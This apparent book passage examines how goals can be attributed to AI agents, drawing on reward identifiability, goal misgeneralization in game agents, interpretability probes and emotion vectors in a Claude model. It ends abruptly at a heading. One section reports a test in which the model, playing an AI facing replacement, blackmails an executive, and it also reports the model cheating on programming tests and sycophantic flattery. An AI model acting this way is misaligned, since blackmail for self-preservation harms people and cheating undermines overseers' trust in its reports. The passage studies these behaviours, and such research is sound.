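Some descriptions of an agent predict the same behaviour in every possible situation. Suppose a device can press either of two buttons and always presses A. It might assign A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, and press the button with the larger number. Or it might assign A −1 and B 0, and press the button with the smaller number. Adding a third button would not distinguish these descriptions, because reversing every sign turns the largest number in any list into the smallest.

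Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how this affects attempts to work out what people want from what they do. They divide an agent into a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*). The planner need not be rational, so they can define an opposite planner, −*p*, which does with any reward function what *p* would do with its negative:

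(−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*)

If we give −*p* the reward −*R*, the two minus signs cancel and the behaviour is *p*(*R*) again. For example, someone who buys chocolate may like it and shop sensibly, or hate it and shop against their own preferences. Which reading is right matters if an AI assistant is supposed to satisfy the person's preferences, because on the second reading it should hide the chocolate.

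Scientists often choose the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence equally well, but the two pairs of planner and reward function are almost equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Adding two minus signs turns a program for one pair into a program for the other, so the shortest programs are almost the same length. One could invent a programming language with a single symbol for one pair and a very long name for the other, but choosing that language would assume the answer.

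They also describe some absurd pairs that are very simple. In one, the coin agent wants nothing, and its planner produces the same behaviour for every reward function. In another, the agent gets a reward at each moment for doing exactly what it does, and it always takes the most rewarding action. Describing either pair takes little more space than describing the behaviour itself.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that for people, a pair we would find reasonable is more complex than these, because it would have to specify our biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for wine or chocolate. This part of their case is weaker. Human behaviour is also complex, and the shortest way to describe it might be to describe people's real desires and ways of reasoning. A reasonable pair would then be about as simple as the absurd ones. But the sign swap doesn't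 depend on this conjecture.

### Different rewards with the same best behaviour

Even if we assume that an agent maximises its reward, its behaviour fits many reward functions. Doubling every reward obviously changes nothing. A less obvious change is potential shaping, which starts by giving each state *s* of the game any number Φ(*s*). The new reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in state *s*′ is

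*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ reduces the value of later rewards, as it did for DQN. What the agent gains on entering a state, it pays back on leaving. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), this lowers the expected total of every way of playing by the same amount, the average of Φ over the starting states. The best way of playing therefore stays the best.

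Take a corridor with a start, a middle and a coin that ends the game. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 in the middle and 0 elsewhere.

| Move | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Middle to coin | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Middle back to start | 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |

An agent that walks straight to the coin gets a total of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 from the original reward and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 from the new one. The new reward gives 9 points for reaching the middle and none for the coin. The agent still goes on to the coin because it loses 1 point for each step it stays in the middle and 10 points if it goes back.

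*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows exactly which reward functions lead to the same behaviour. If an agent sometimes makes mistakes but makes worse ones less often, two reward functions give it the same behaviour only if they differ by potential shaping or by changes that leave the average reward for each action the same. An example of such a change is giving 5 points for certain instead of a coin toss for 10 points or nothing. If the agent never makes mistakes, even more reward functions fit, because its behaviour doesn't show how much worse the other actions would have been.

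We can treat most of these differences as different ways of scoring the same goal, but an agent can also come to value a means for its own sake. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. They trained it on levels with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Potential shaping can't explain this, because any reward for a spare key would cancel out by the end of the game.

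### What an observer can infer

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists conditions under which experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal. The conditions are that nothing about the environment is hidden, the agent always maximises its reward, it copes perfectly with new environments, and the observer can design those environments. These assumptions exclude the hardest cases in CoinRun, because an agent that always maximises its reward cannot be perverse, and one that copes perfectly with new environments would recognise a coin anywhere.

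Arghal and colleagues doubt that language-model agents meet these conditions. They told one such agent to cross a grid to a goal square, and some grids also contained a key that opened nothing. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. These figures could mean that the agent had a weak goal of getting the key, or that its only goal was to reach the goal square and it was easily distracted.

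In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved limits on how well an agent's past behaviour can predict its choices in a new setting. Most of their theorems assume that the observer knows the agent's goal but not how the agent thinks the world works. In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, to maximise a health score between 0 and 1. It knows exactly how each treatment affects ordinary patients. Its new patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a level only 40% of the earlier patients had.

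The earlier data do not show how the other 60% would have responded to treatment at that level. The AI could therefore expect A to score anywhere from 0.4 lower than B to 0.8 higher, on average. Even an observer who knows the AI's goal can't rule out either choice.

The range widens if the AI pursues a substitute for the health score. If the substitute is good at least 90% of the time when a patient's health is good, the AI could expect A to be up to 0.64 worse than B or up to 0.82 better. If the observer knows nothing about how the substitute relates to health, the range runs from −1 to 1, so the AI's past behaviour rules out nothing. Bellot and colleagues' results therefore support inferences about an unknown goal only if the observer knows how it relates to a known one.

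### Looking inside the agent

The coin agent's network has an "actor", which chooses the moves, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come. The training method uses these estimates to improve the actor. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the wall was passable, the estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went straight through. The critic's estimates therefore suggest that the goal is to reach the wall, while the actor's behaviour suggests that it is to go right. The actor is better evidence of the agent's goal because the critic has no part in choosing moves after training.

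The researchers also calculated which pixels raised the critic's estimate and which lowered it. Dangerous buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise it. Because the signs of these effects were so hard to interpret, the researchers looked only at their sizes.

Even if an internal number guides an agent's choices, someone has to decide whether it is a value or a cost. Suppose we open two of the button devices. One stores 1 for A and 0 for B and presses the button with the larger number. The other stores −1 for A and 0 for B and presses the button with the smaller number. We can tell them apart by adding 5 to the number for B, which makes the first device switch to B and leaves the second pressing A. This shows only that the first device picks the higher number and the second picks the lower, not that one likes A and the other hates it.

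We naturally call the first device's numbers values and the second's costs, because both devices then aim at A. Calling the first device's numbers costs, and saying that it seeks them out, would be another relabelling, like reading low voltage as 1 in a logic gate. If a goal is what a system's internal workings steer it towards, as with the thermostat's target temperature, both devices have the same goal. For machines this simple, the sign swap seems to change only how we describe them.

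This is less clearly true of people, who can try to do one thing and end up doing another. A reader of Armstrong's work objected that two physical people could differ even if the formulas for them are equally simple, since one could be competently seeking good outcomes and the other incompetently seeking bad ones. Armstrong replies in the essay *Preferences as an instinctive stance* that having certain preferences is an interpretation we choose for some purpose, rather than a fact about the world.

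A brain or a program could contain a separate step that reverses its own verdicts, and an investigator could find it. The investigator would still have to decide whether to count that step as part of the planner or part of the reward. If it belongs to the planner, the person has bad aims and fails to achieve them, and if it belongs to the reward, the person has good aims and achieves them. People also give other evidence that usually favours one reading, such as relief, regret and the mistakes they correct when someone points them out, but the button devices give no such evidence.

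### Giving the interpreter all the physical facts

Philosophers have faced a similar problem in interpreting speakers, whose beliefs and meanings have to be worked out together. Suppose a stranger looks at a large dog and shouts "Ionlay!", which we have taken to mean that a lion is present. Either we have misunderstood the word or the stranger has mistaken the dog for a lion. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson imagines an interpreter who does not know the speaker's language or have detailed information about the speaker's beliefs and intentions. This interpreter still has somewhat more to go on than bodily movements. According to Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Davidson's problem starts from a person's beliefs as that person would put them, so the interpreter knows which sentences the speaker accepts but not what they mean.

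Lewis gives the interpreter every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his past, all his particles and how he would behave in other circumstances. For the coin agent, these facts would include its weights, activations and whole training. Lewis asks how the physical facts determine Karl's beliefs and desires, not how anyone could discover them in practice. He thinks the facts do this through principles people already use to understand one another. One is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another, the principle of charity, is that he should believe and want what he ought to, allowing for mistakes his experience makes understandable.

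The requirement of good reasons rules out the perverse chocolate buyer, since hating chocolate is not a good reason to buy it. A complete physical description would not rule out such a buyer by itself. Armstrong and Mindermann would call the requirement a normative assumption, one that observing the agent cannot supply. Lewis regards it as part of the meaning of "belief" and "desire", so someone who rejected it would no longer be talking about desires. On his view, we are justified in ignoring the sign swap even though no experiment on the agent could exclude it.

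Lewis's principles are less helpful in deciding whether the coin agent wants the coin or wants to go right. Given its training, it is understandable that the agent would mistakenly expect coins on the right, so charity allows us to say that it wants the coin. Wanting to go right would give it an equally good reason for running right, without requiring a mistake. Lewis accepts that some questions about Karl may have no single answer, even given all the physical facts. In that case, both answers would apply equally to any physical duplicate of Karl.

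### Judging a goal by what it predicts

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, uses prediction to test whether a system has beliefs. One can predict what an alarm clock will do from its physics, or by assuming that it will work as designed. Dennett's third method, the intentional stance, is to treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. He holds that any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word", and that no further discovery inside the system is needed. But he also calls belief a perfectly objective phenomenon, although only someone who uses the method can detect it, so he does not think that an observer may attribute whatever goal they like.

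Langosco and colleagues compare predictions in much the same way when they define goal misgeneralization. They calculate how probable an agent's path would be if it were trying to reach some place, and if it were following a fixed rule about what to do next to a wall or an open square. In a simulated grid, they made paths that led to where the goal used to be. These scored 14.1 assuming a goal and 30 assuming a rule, with lower scores meaning a better prediction. Paths that mostly wandered at random scored 72 and 69, so the rule predicted them slightly better. The researchers considered only goals of reaching a square, never goals of avoiding one, so they had fixed the sign of the goal in advance.

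By Dennett's standard, no further fact settles whether an agent is maximising a reward or minimising its opposite, because the two descriptions predict the same behaviour everywhere. Armstrong objects that prediction is not the only reason to attribute preferences. An assistant trying to satisfy someone's preferences has to know whether the person likes or dislikes something, even if both answers predict the person's behaviour equally well. Dennett could reply that his method already assumes the person is rational, and a rational person who hated chocolate would not keep buying it.

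The method also gives some reason to say that the coin agent is trying to go right, rather than that it wants the coin and is mistaken about where to find it. If it had a belief about the coin's position, seeing the coin somewhere else should change that belief. Its network had no memory of earlier frames, so it could not learn during a level that it had been wrong, and it ran past coins in full view. We can therefore predict what it will do without supposing that it mistakenly expects the coin on the right.

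## A maze agent whose target can be read and moved: what internal evidence adds

When the coin agent ran past the coin, its behaviour could not show for certain whether it had a different goal or had the coin as its goal but failed to recognise it. Langosco and colleagues had also trained networks to find cheese in a maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) later looked for the goal inside one of these networks, which had 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every point of an image, so its activations keep the layout of the scene.

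The network received a picture of the maze and earned 10 points for reaching the cheese, which ended the level. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When Mini and colleagues tested the agent on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top-right corner.

To find out what determined whether the agent went to the cheese or the corner, Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 runs in which the routes to the two split at a fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, so that is how often a guess of "cheese" would be right. A statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese if the cheese was near the corner, a short walk from the fork, or close to the fork in a straight line. The researchers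 concluded that the network had several goals and that the layout of the maze affected which one it pursued.

The straight-line distance should not matter to an agent that only wants to reach the cheese quickly, because it has to walk around the walls. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit. The evidence for this is thin, because leaving out the straight-line distance reduced the model's accuracy only to 81.7%, and in four of 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, the distance had no effect or the opposite effect. The cheese's distance from the corner mattered much more, since accuracy fell to 75.9% without it.

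### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a grid with 16 rows and 16 columns. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese and found that the high activations in 11 of the channels moved with it.

To test whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced their activations with those from a second maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should affect the network's move only when the cheese is somewhere else in the second maze. Across 200 mazes, the most probable move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore seem to carry mostly the cheese's position, but also something else.

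A second measurement gave a weaker result. Substituting activations from mazes with a random cheese position changed move probabilities by an average of 1.26% across every square of 30 mazes, compared with 0.88% when the cheese position was the same. For 11 other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. An average over all squares can hide large changes at a few forks, which may explain why the difference was so small.

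Mini and colleagues then manually set a single activation in one channel to a high value, and the agent often walked to the corresponding square and ignored the real cheese. They also removed the cheese and calculated the average probability of a correct step on the way to each chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These probabilities are per step, not per route. An agent that takes each correct step with probability 0.647 will complete a ten-step route without a detour only about 1% of the time.

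The agent was harder to redirect to squares far from its usual route to the corner. Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too. Someone who monitored only these 11 channels could miss some of what draws the agent to the cheese.

In another experiment, the researchers recorded the activations at the start of a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from the activations at every later step. This made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork, and in many mazes it behaved as if there were no cheese. Adding the difference had no effect. A difference calculated in one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. This suggests that the subtraction hid the cheese at one place rather than removing a general desire for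 it.

### Cheese, a yellow patch or a place to go

The 11 channels carry the cheese's position and affect where the agent goes, so it is reasonable to say they represent its target. But they could resemble either a thermostat's reading or its setting. A high activation might mean "the cheese is here", with later layers determining whether the agent goes there, or it might mean "go here".

One experiment favours the first interpretation. When Mini and colleagues copied in activations from a maze where the cheese was far from the top right, the agent ignored the new position, just as it often ignored real cheese there. If the activations meant "go here", we might expect the agent to have gone there. However, they could mean "go here" but influence the agent less than its tendency to head for the corner.

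It is also unclear whether the channels respond to cheese or to any yellow patch, since the two always occurred together in training. The table shows three tests that could help. The last requires further training in mazes where a red border means that the agent loses points for touching the cheese.

| If the channels mark | A yellow square | A grey piece of cheese | Cheese inside a red border |
|---|---|---|---|
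| Cheese | Low activation | High activation | High activation |
| A yellow patch | High activation | Low activation | High activation |
| A place to go | High only if the agent heads there | High only if the agent heads there | Low activation |

The further training might itself change what the channels carry, so the researchers would need to check them before and after it.

Tests with new objects can also show that none of the obvious descriptions of an agent's goal is right. Langosco and colleagues found that an agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek followed this up in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), training over 1,000 agents. In one experiment, they trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. Most also preferred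 the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many chose the line and others chose the gem.

This seems to result from how the agents receive colours. Each image reaches them as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is high in both red and green. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line from the green numbers alone would also respond to a green line, while one that used the red numbers would not. In a version with plain black backgrounds, an agent's preference for green over red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference for the yellow gem over a red line, so something else must explain the rest. One agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, so it may have learned the line's shape.

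Similar tests on the maze network might show that its channels respond to high numbers in the green grid. They would not settle whether the channels represent those numbers or the cheese that earned the reward. A network with the same weights, trained on a game in which the same picture stood for a lamp, would give the same result in every test. Neander's principle suggests that the channels represent whatever they respond to, while Millikan's suggests that they represent the cheese, because training kept these weights for helping the agent reach it.

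### Agents that work out a route

An agent could be drawn to a marked square without working out how to get there. We have better evidence of a goal if the agent chooses its steps because of where they lead. Researchers have looked for this in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to choose its actions. They trained linear probes on an agent that had learned Sokoban by reinforcement, without a built-in model of the game. For each square, the probes read whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes that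 received only the board. The directions they read usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and became more accurate when the agent had extra time before its first move.

Bush and colleagues then built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route to a target. It normally took the short route. They changed its activations so that the probes would read "never" along the short route and the correct direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent then took the long route to the boxes in 90% to 99% of levels and pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81%. Changes based on random probes succeeded in only 4% to 34%. The agent therefore forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, consisting mainly of examples in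 which a planned route was blocked and the agent switched to another.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025). Some of its channels record routes directly. For example, a high activation in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. The weights between channels extend each route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a route meets a wall, negative activations spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace it.

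When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped the 59 route channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced the share by 10.5%. The number of channels explains only part of this difference, because blocking 37 randomly chosen route channels still reduced the share solved by 41.3%. They found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other networks.

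These results are stronger evidence of a goal than the cheese channels. The Sokoban network builds its routes partly by working backwards from the target squares, so it chooses pushes because they lead there. An agent that only followed a rule such as "go right" would not need to represent an end point.

A network can look ahead without always acting on the result. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) examines Leela, a chess network that takes in a board and gives a probability for each legal move. In 2024, Erik Jenner and others found that Leela represents later moves in the solution to a puzzle, and that interfering with the squares involved strongly affects its choice of move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) recounts these findings, but its subtitle is "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead".

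Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, found another case of models encoding information that did not seem to affect their actions. They studied small language models trained with reinforcement learning to play tic-tac-toe. Probes perfectly distinguished boards that can occur in a game from boards that cannot, yet the models played ordinary moves on both. If the models had a goal that depended on the board being possible, these probes would not have revealed it.

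### Judging a language model by its own map

In their 2026 study in which a useless key distracted a language-model agent, Arghal and colleagues also looked inside the agent for a map and plans. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. It received the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7-by-7 to 15-by-15 and from open spaces to mazes. For each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, the researchers made ten grids and ran the agent ten times on each.

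The share of steps on a shortest path fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in the most maze-like ones. Reflecting or rotating the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. A habit such as always going right would probably have shown up in these tests.

An agent that is aiming for the goal square can still step away from it if its internal map is wrong. Suppose the goal is two squares to the right, but the agent's map puts it one square to the left. The agent will then go left, which is the correct step according to its map. If we compare its steps only with the real grid, every wrong step looks like evidence that it isn't aiming for the goal square. For the coin agent, it was hard to tell this kind of mistake from a different goal.

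Arghal and colleagues recovered the map by training probes to read what was on each square from activations recorded just before the model began to reason. A non-linear probe was right about 70% to 75% of the time, while a linear one was right 39% of the time on 11-by-11 grids. The map was imprecise, but on average it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. They then found the shortest paths on this map. On average, 57.9% of the steps that were wrong on the real grid were correct on the map. More than half of the agent's mistakes might therefore come from a poor map rather than from a different goal or no goal.

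Other figures from the study make this less certain. The agent's steps were correct 82.5% of the time on the recovered map and about 87% of the time on the real grid. If the agent had been following the recovered map, we would expect its steps to be correct more often on that map than on the real grid. Most steps that were wrong on the map were right on the real grid, so the probe must miss information that the agent uses.

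Arghal and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from choosing one position each for the agent and the goal when the map is blurred. When they allowed several likely positions, the steps fitted the map better than they fitted the real grid. But allowing more positions also makes more steps count as correct, so some improvement was inevitable. Some wrong steps would count as correct even on a map with random errors, and we would need to know how many to interpret the 57.9%.

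The researchers also trained a probe to predict the agent's next ten steps together. The probe got the first step right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the model reasoned, the probe got all of the first five steps right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is easy to beat here because a path often continues in the same direction for several steps.

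Interventions gave less support. The researchers copied activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else into one layer at a time, and this never changed the agent's step in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once could change it, but at the tokens that describe the grid, this is almost the same as giving the model a different grid. The probes show that the model contains information about the map and its next steps, but the study hasn't shown that the recovered map guides the model. The evidence that an internal state guides movement is stronger for the maze network, where changing one activation was often enough to redirect the agent.

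### Whether the goal is inside the agent

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers can find goals by examining internal states. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They argue that its goal is still cheese, because the environment partly determines what the goal is. They also point out that different mechanisms can produce the same goal, so a probe that finds it in one system may fail in another. In their view, a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well a way of modelling a system fits that system.

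The mouse example supports externalism about goals, and the same question arises for the maze network, whose channels might respond only to something yellow. A fact can be objective even if it depends on something outside the agent. For example, which identical twin a photograph shows depends on who stood in front of the camera, so there is a correct answer even though nobody can tell from the print. Similarly, a researcher can check which object earned the maze agent its reward and combine this with what the channels show.

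The variety of possible mechanisms makes it hard to build one probe that works on every network, but researchers can still study each network separately, as Taufeeque and colleagues did with their five.

Rajcic and Søgaard support their argument with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clusters of points, but the clusters differed. They then tested whether linear and non-linear classifiers could identify each network's task from its raw weights. With enough networks for a reliable result, both kinds of classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded.

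However, the small networks only sorted points. They took no actions and had no evident state that marked an outcome to bring about, so it is doubtful that they had goals. Being trained for a task is not enough to give a network a goal, since a pocket calculator also has a task.

The failed probes also don't show that the weights lacked information about which task the network was trained on. The weights determine how the network sorts every point, so someone could run it on examples from both tasks and see which task it gets right. If it gets both right, the two tasks did not require different solutions, and the weights need not indicate which one it was trained on.

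A probe can miss something that the weights determine. Suppose a network multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and outputs yes if the result is positive. It outputs yes for positive inputs if *a* and *b* have the same sign, and for negative inputs if their signs differ. Neither weight alone determines which inputs get a yes, and no weighted sum of the two separates the cases. A non-linear probe could learn the rule here, but a larger network has many such combinations of weights, and 1,000 examples may be too few to learn them.

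Mini and colleagues had an easier task because they studied one network while it was running. They could move the cheese, see which activations changed, and then change those activations directly. But this method works only if the network has a state that marks the target. Rajcic and Søgaard cite recordings of mouse brain cells that tracked the animals' progress through a task, and argue that an animal can reach a goal without representing it. If some networks work this way, researchers might find no representation of a target inside an agent that still reliably reaches one.

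## Language model features labelled as goals, motives or traits

The maze agent was looking for cheese, so researchers could move the cheese and see which activations followed it, but they can't do this for a goal such as flattering people. With language models, they often start from a feature, work out a name for it, and test what it does. One such name is "sycophancy", which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. A feature could get this name for several reasons other than being a motive, even though the name can suggest that researchers have found one.

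### How a feature gets its name

Researchers sometimes name individual units, but they also use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that takes the activations *x* from one layer of a model and rebuilds them as a sum of fixed directions:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a direction that is the same for every text, and each *f* is the current strength of that feature. Training makes the sum match *x* closely while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. Nobody decides in advance what the directions should stand for.

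The best-known example, which Chalmers describes, is Anthropic's 2024 study of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, of which only about 100 were active at a time. Researchers name a feature by looking for what the texts that activate it most have in common. Because there were so many features, Claude did much of this work. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable. Researchers can also amplify a feature by adding more of its direction while the model is writing. One feature was most active on passages about the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made Claude talk about the bridge constantly.

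A label can therefore be based on what activates a feature, what the feature does, or both. "Golden Gate Bridge" is a fairly safe label, even though other bridges also activate the feature, because readers won't mistake it for a trait or goal of the model. "Sycophancy" is riskier because it could refer to a concept or to the model's own behaviour. Chalmers points out that the feature with this name was active when the model was being sycophantic, and that someone can flatter people without having the concept of flattery.

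### Four meanings of "sycophancy"

The label "sycophancy" on a feature could mean that the model is reading about sycophancy, representing the concept, being sycophantic, or aiming to be sycophantic. These meanings lead to different predictions.

| What the feature marks | When it should be active | What amplifying it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading about sycophancy | The model reads a story about a courtier who flatters a king | Make the model find flattery in texts that contain none |
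| The concept of sycophancy | It reads the story, or considers how to avoid flattering someone | Make it mention flattery, perhaps to criticise it |
| Being sycophantic | It praises a user's bad poem | Make it praise more |
| Aiming to be sycophantic | It works out what would please the user | Make it do whatever it expects to please the user |

The courtier story separates the first two meanings from the others if the model only summarises the story and does not flatter anyone. Researchers could separate reading about flattery from having the concept by using a conversation that never mentions flattery, in which the model decides to be frank about a bad poem. A feature for the concept might be active during that decision, but a feature that only detects flattery in a text should not be.

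A habit of sycophancy is harder to separate from an aim to please. Suppose a user has written a good poem, and an earlier remark shows the model that they enjoy harsh reviews. Amplifying a sycophancy feature will produce more praise if the feature drives a habit of praising, but it should make the model attack the poem if the feature drives an aim to please. This test requires that the user not ask for a harsh review, because the model might then only be following an instruction.

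### Emotion vectors and what they change

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, instead started with names and looked for features to match. They listed 171 words for emotions and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write, for each word, 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over each set of stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed directions that accounted for much of the variation in the model's activations on emotionally neutral text. This left one direction, or vector, for each emotion.

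The vectors responded to more than emotional words. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, although the user sounded just as cheerful.

The model used much the same emotion vectors for whoever was speaking, whether or not that was the Assistant, the character in whose voice the model replies. It used a different set for the other person in the conversation. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference. An active "afraid" vector could therefore represent the fear of the user, a fictional character or the Assistant.

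Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting record of a speaker's emotion. They trained a probe to choose among 15 emotions, and it was right 76% of the time even when the speaker was hiding the emotion, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran the probe on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little to do with emotion. They concluded that it had probably learned quirks of its training conversations.

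The "loving" vector affected sycophancy. When a user said that their late grandfather was communicating by flickering the lights, the vector was most active in the supportive opening of the reply and less active where the model gently disagreed. When another user believed that their paintings predicted the future, the model normally suggested coincidence and ways to test the belief, but with "loving" added it told the user they had a profound gift. Subtracting "loving" made the model less sycophantic in general, but also harsher.

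Someone who found this vector through its effects might have called it "sycophancy". The stories it came from suggest that it stands for affection, which can lead to flattery. Neither label shows that the model is trying to flatter anyone.

The largest effects came from a test in which the model plays Alex, an AI system with access to a company's email. Alex learns that another system will soon replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version was so aware of being tested that it never blackmailed Kyle. They added or subtracted vectors scaled to 5% of the typical size of the model's activations.

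| Change to the activations | Runs in which the model blackmailed Kyle |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% |

They found a similar pattern in seven programming tasks that the model could pass only by cheating. It cheated about 5% of the time when they strongly subtracted "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they strongly added it. In one example with "desperate" added, the model's written reasoning showed no sign of desperation, so someone who read only the transcript would have missed what was influencing it.

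These experiments show that the "desperate" vector contributes to blackmail and cheating, but not that it represents a goal, since a person can be desperate for money, for sleep or to pass an exam. If the model had a goal in the blackmail test, it was presumably to prevent Alex's replacement, and none of the vectors represents that goal. The vectors seem to affect how drastic the model's actions are and how well it plans. With "angry" strongly added, for example, the model told the whole company about the affair and so could no longer use it to blackmail Kyle.

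Another experiment seems closer to measuring what the model wants. Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between pairs of activities and used the choices to calculate an Elo rating for each activity. Adding the "blissful" vector to the activations for the words describing an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. But the vectors could have changed how pleasant the activity seemed without changing what the model wanted, just as hearing that a party will be dull may keep you at home without changing how much you like good parties.

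### Emotions or ideas about emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model has "functional emotions", meaning that it behaves like a person under the influence of an emotion and that internal representations of the emotion cause this behaviour. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) reply that the study found representations of emotion concepts, not the emotions themselves. When people are afraid, their attention narrows, they decide faster, and these changes last until the danger has passed. Goldenberg and Gross see nothing like this in Claude. They also doubt that an emotion should have a single consistent pattern, because a review of hundreds of brain-imaging studies found no such patterns in people.

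The point about consistency is weak, because averaging 1,200 stories produces one vector for an emotion however much the individual cases vary. The other objection is right that evidence is missing, since the study mostly measured what the model wrote or chose. But Goldenberg and Gross go too far in saying that the model's attention doesn't narrow. A language model's current activations determine which earlier words it draws on, so adding a vector could change this, and researchers could measure whether it does.

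*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) raises a different doubt. A model could represent fear while attributing it to a user or a fictional character, and the feature would still affect what the model wrote, because such features help to predict text. Desperate characters in novels do reckless things, so a model that represents a character as desperate will tend to write that the character does something reckless. To have an emotion of its own, the model would need states that follow its own history and circumstances and that human ideas about emotion do not fully explain. The "desperate" vector became more active as the model kept failing a programming test, but this does not meet that standard, because a human programmer in a story would become desperate too.

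Sofroniew and colleagues also compare the model to an author writing a character, but they argue that the vectors still matter. The model does its work by playing the Assistant, so whatever shapes the character shapes what the model does. If the model controlled a real email account, Kyle would receive the threat whether the desperation belonged to the model or only to Alex, the character it was playing. But if the desperation belongs only to Alex, the goal of avoiding replacement may also belong only to Alex, and may disappear when the model plays someone else.

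### From active concepts to goals

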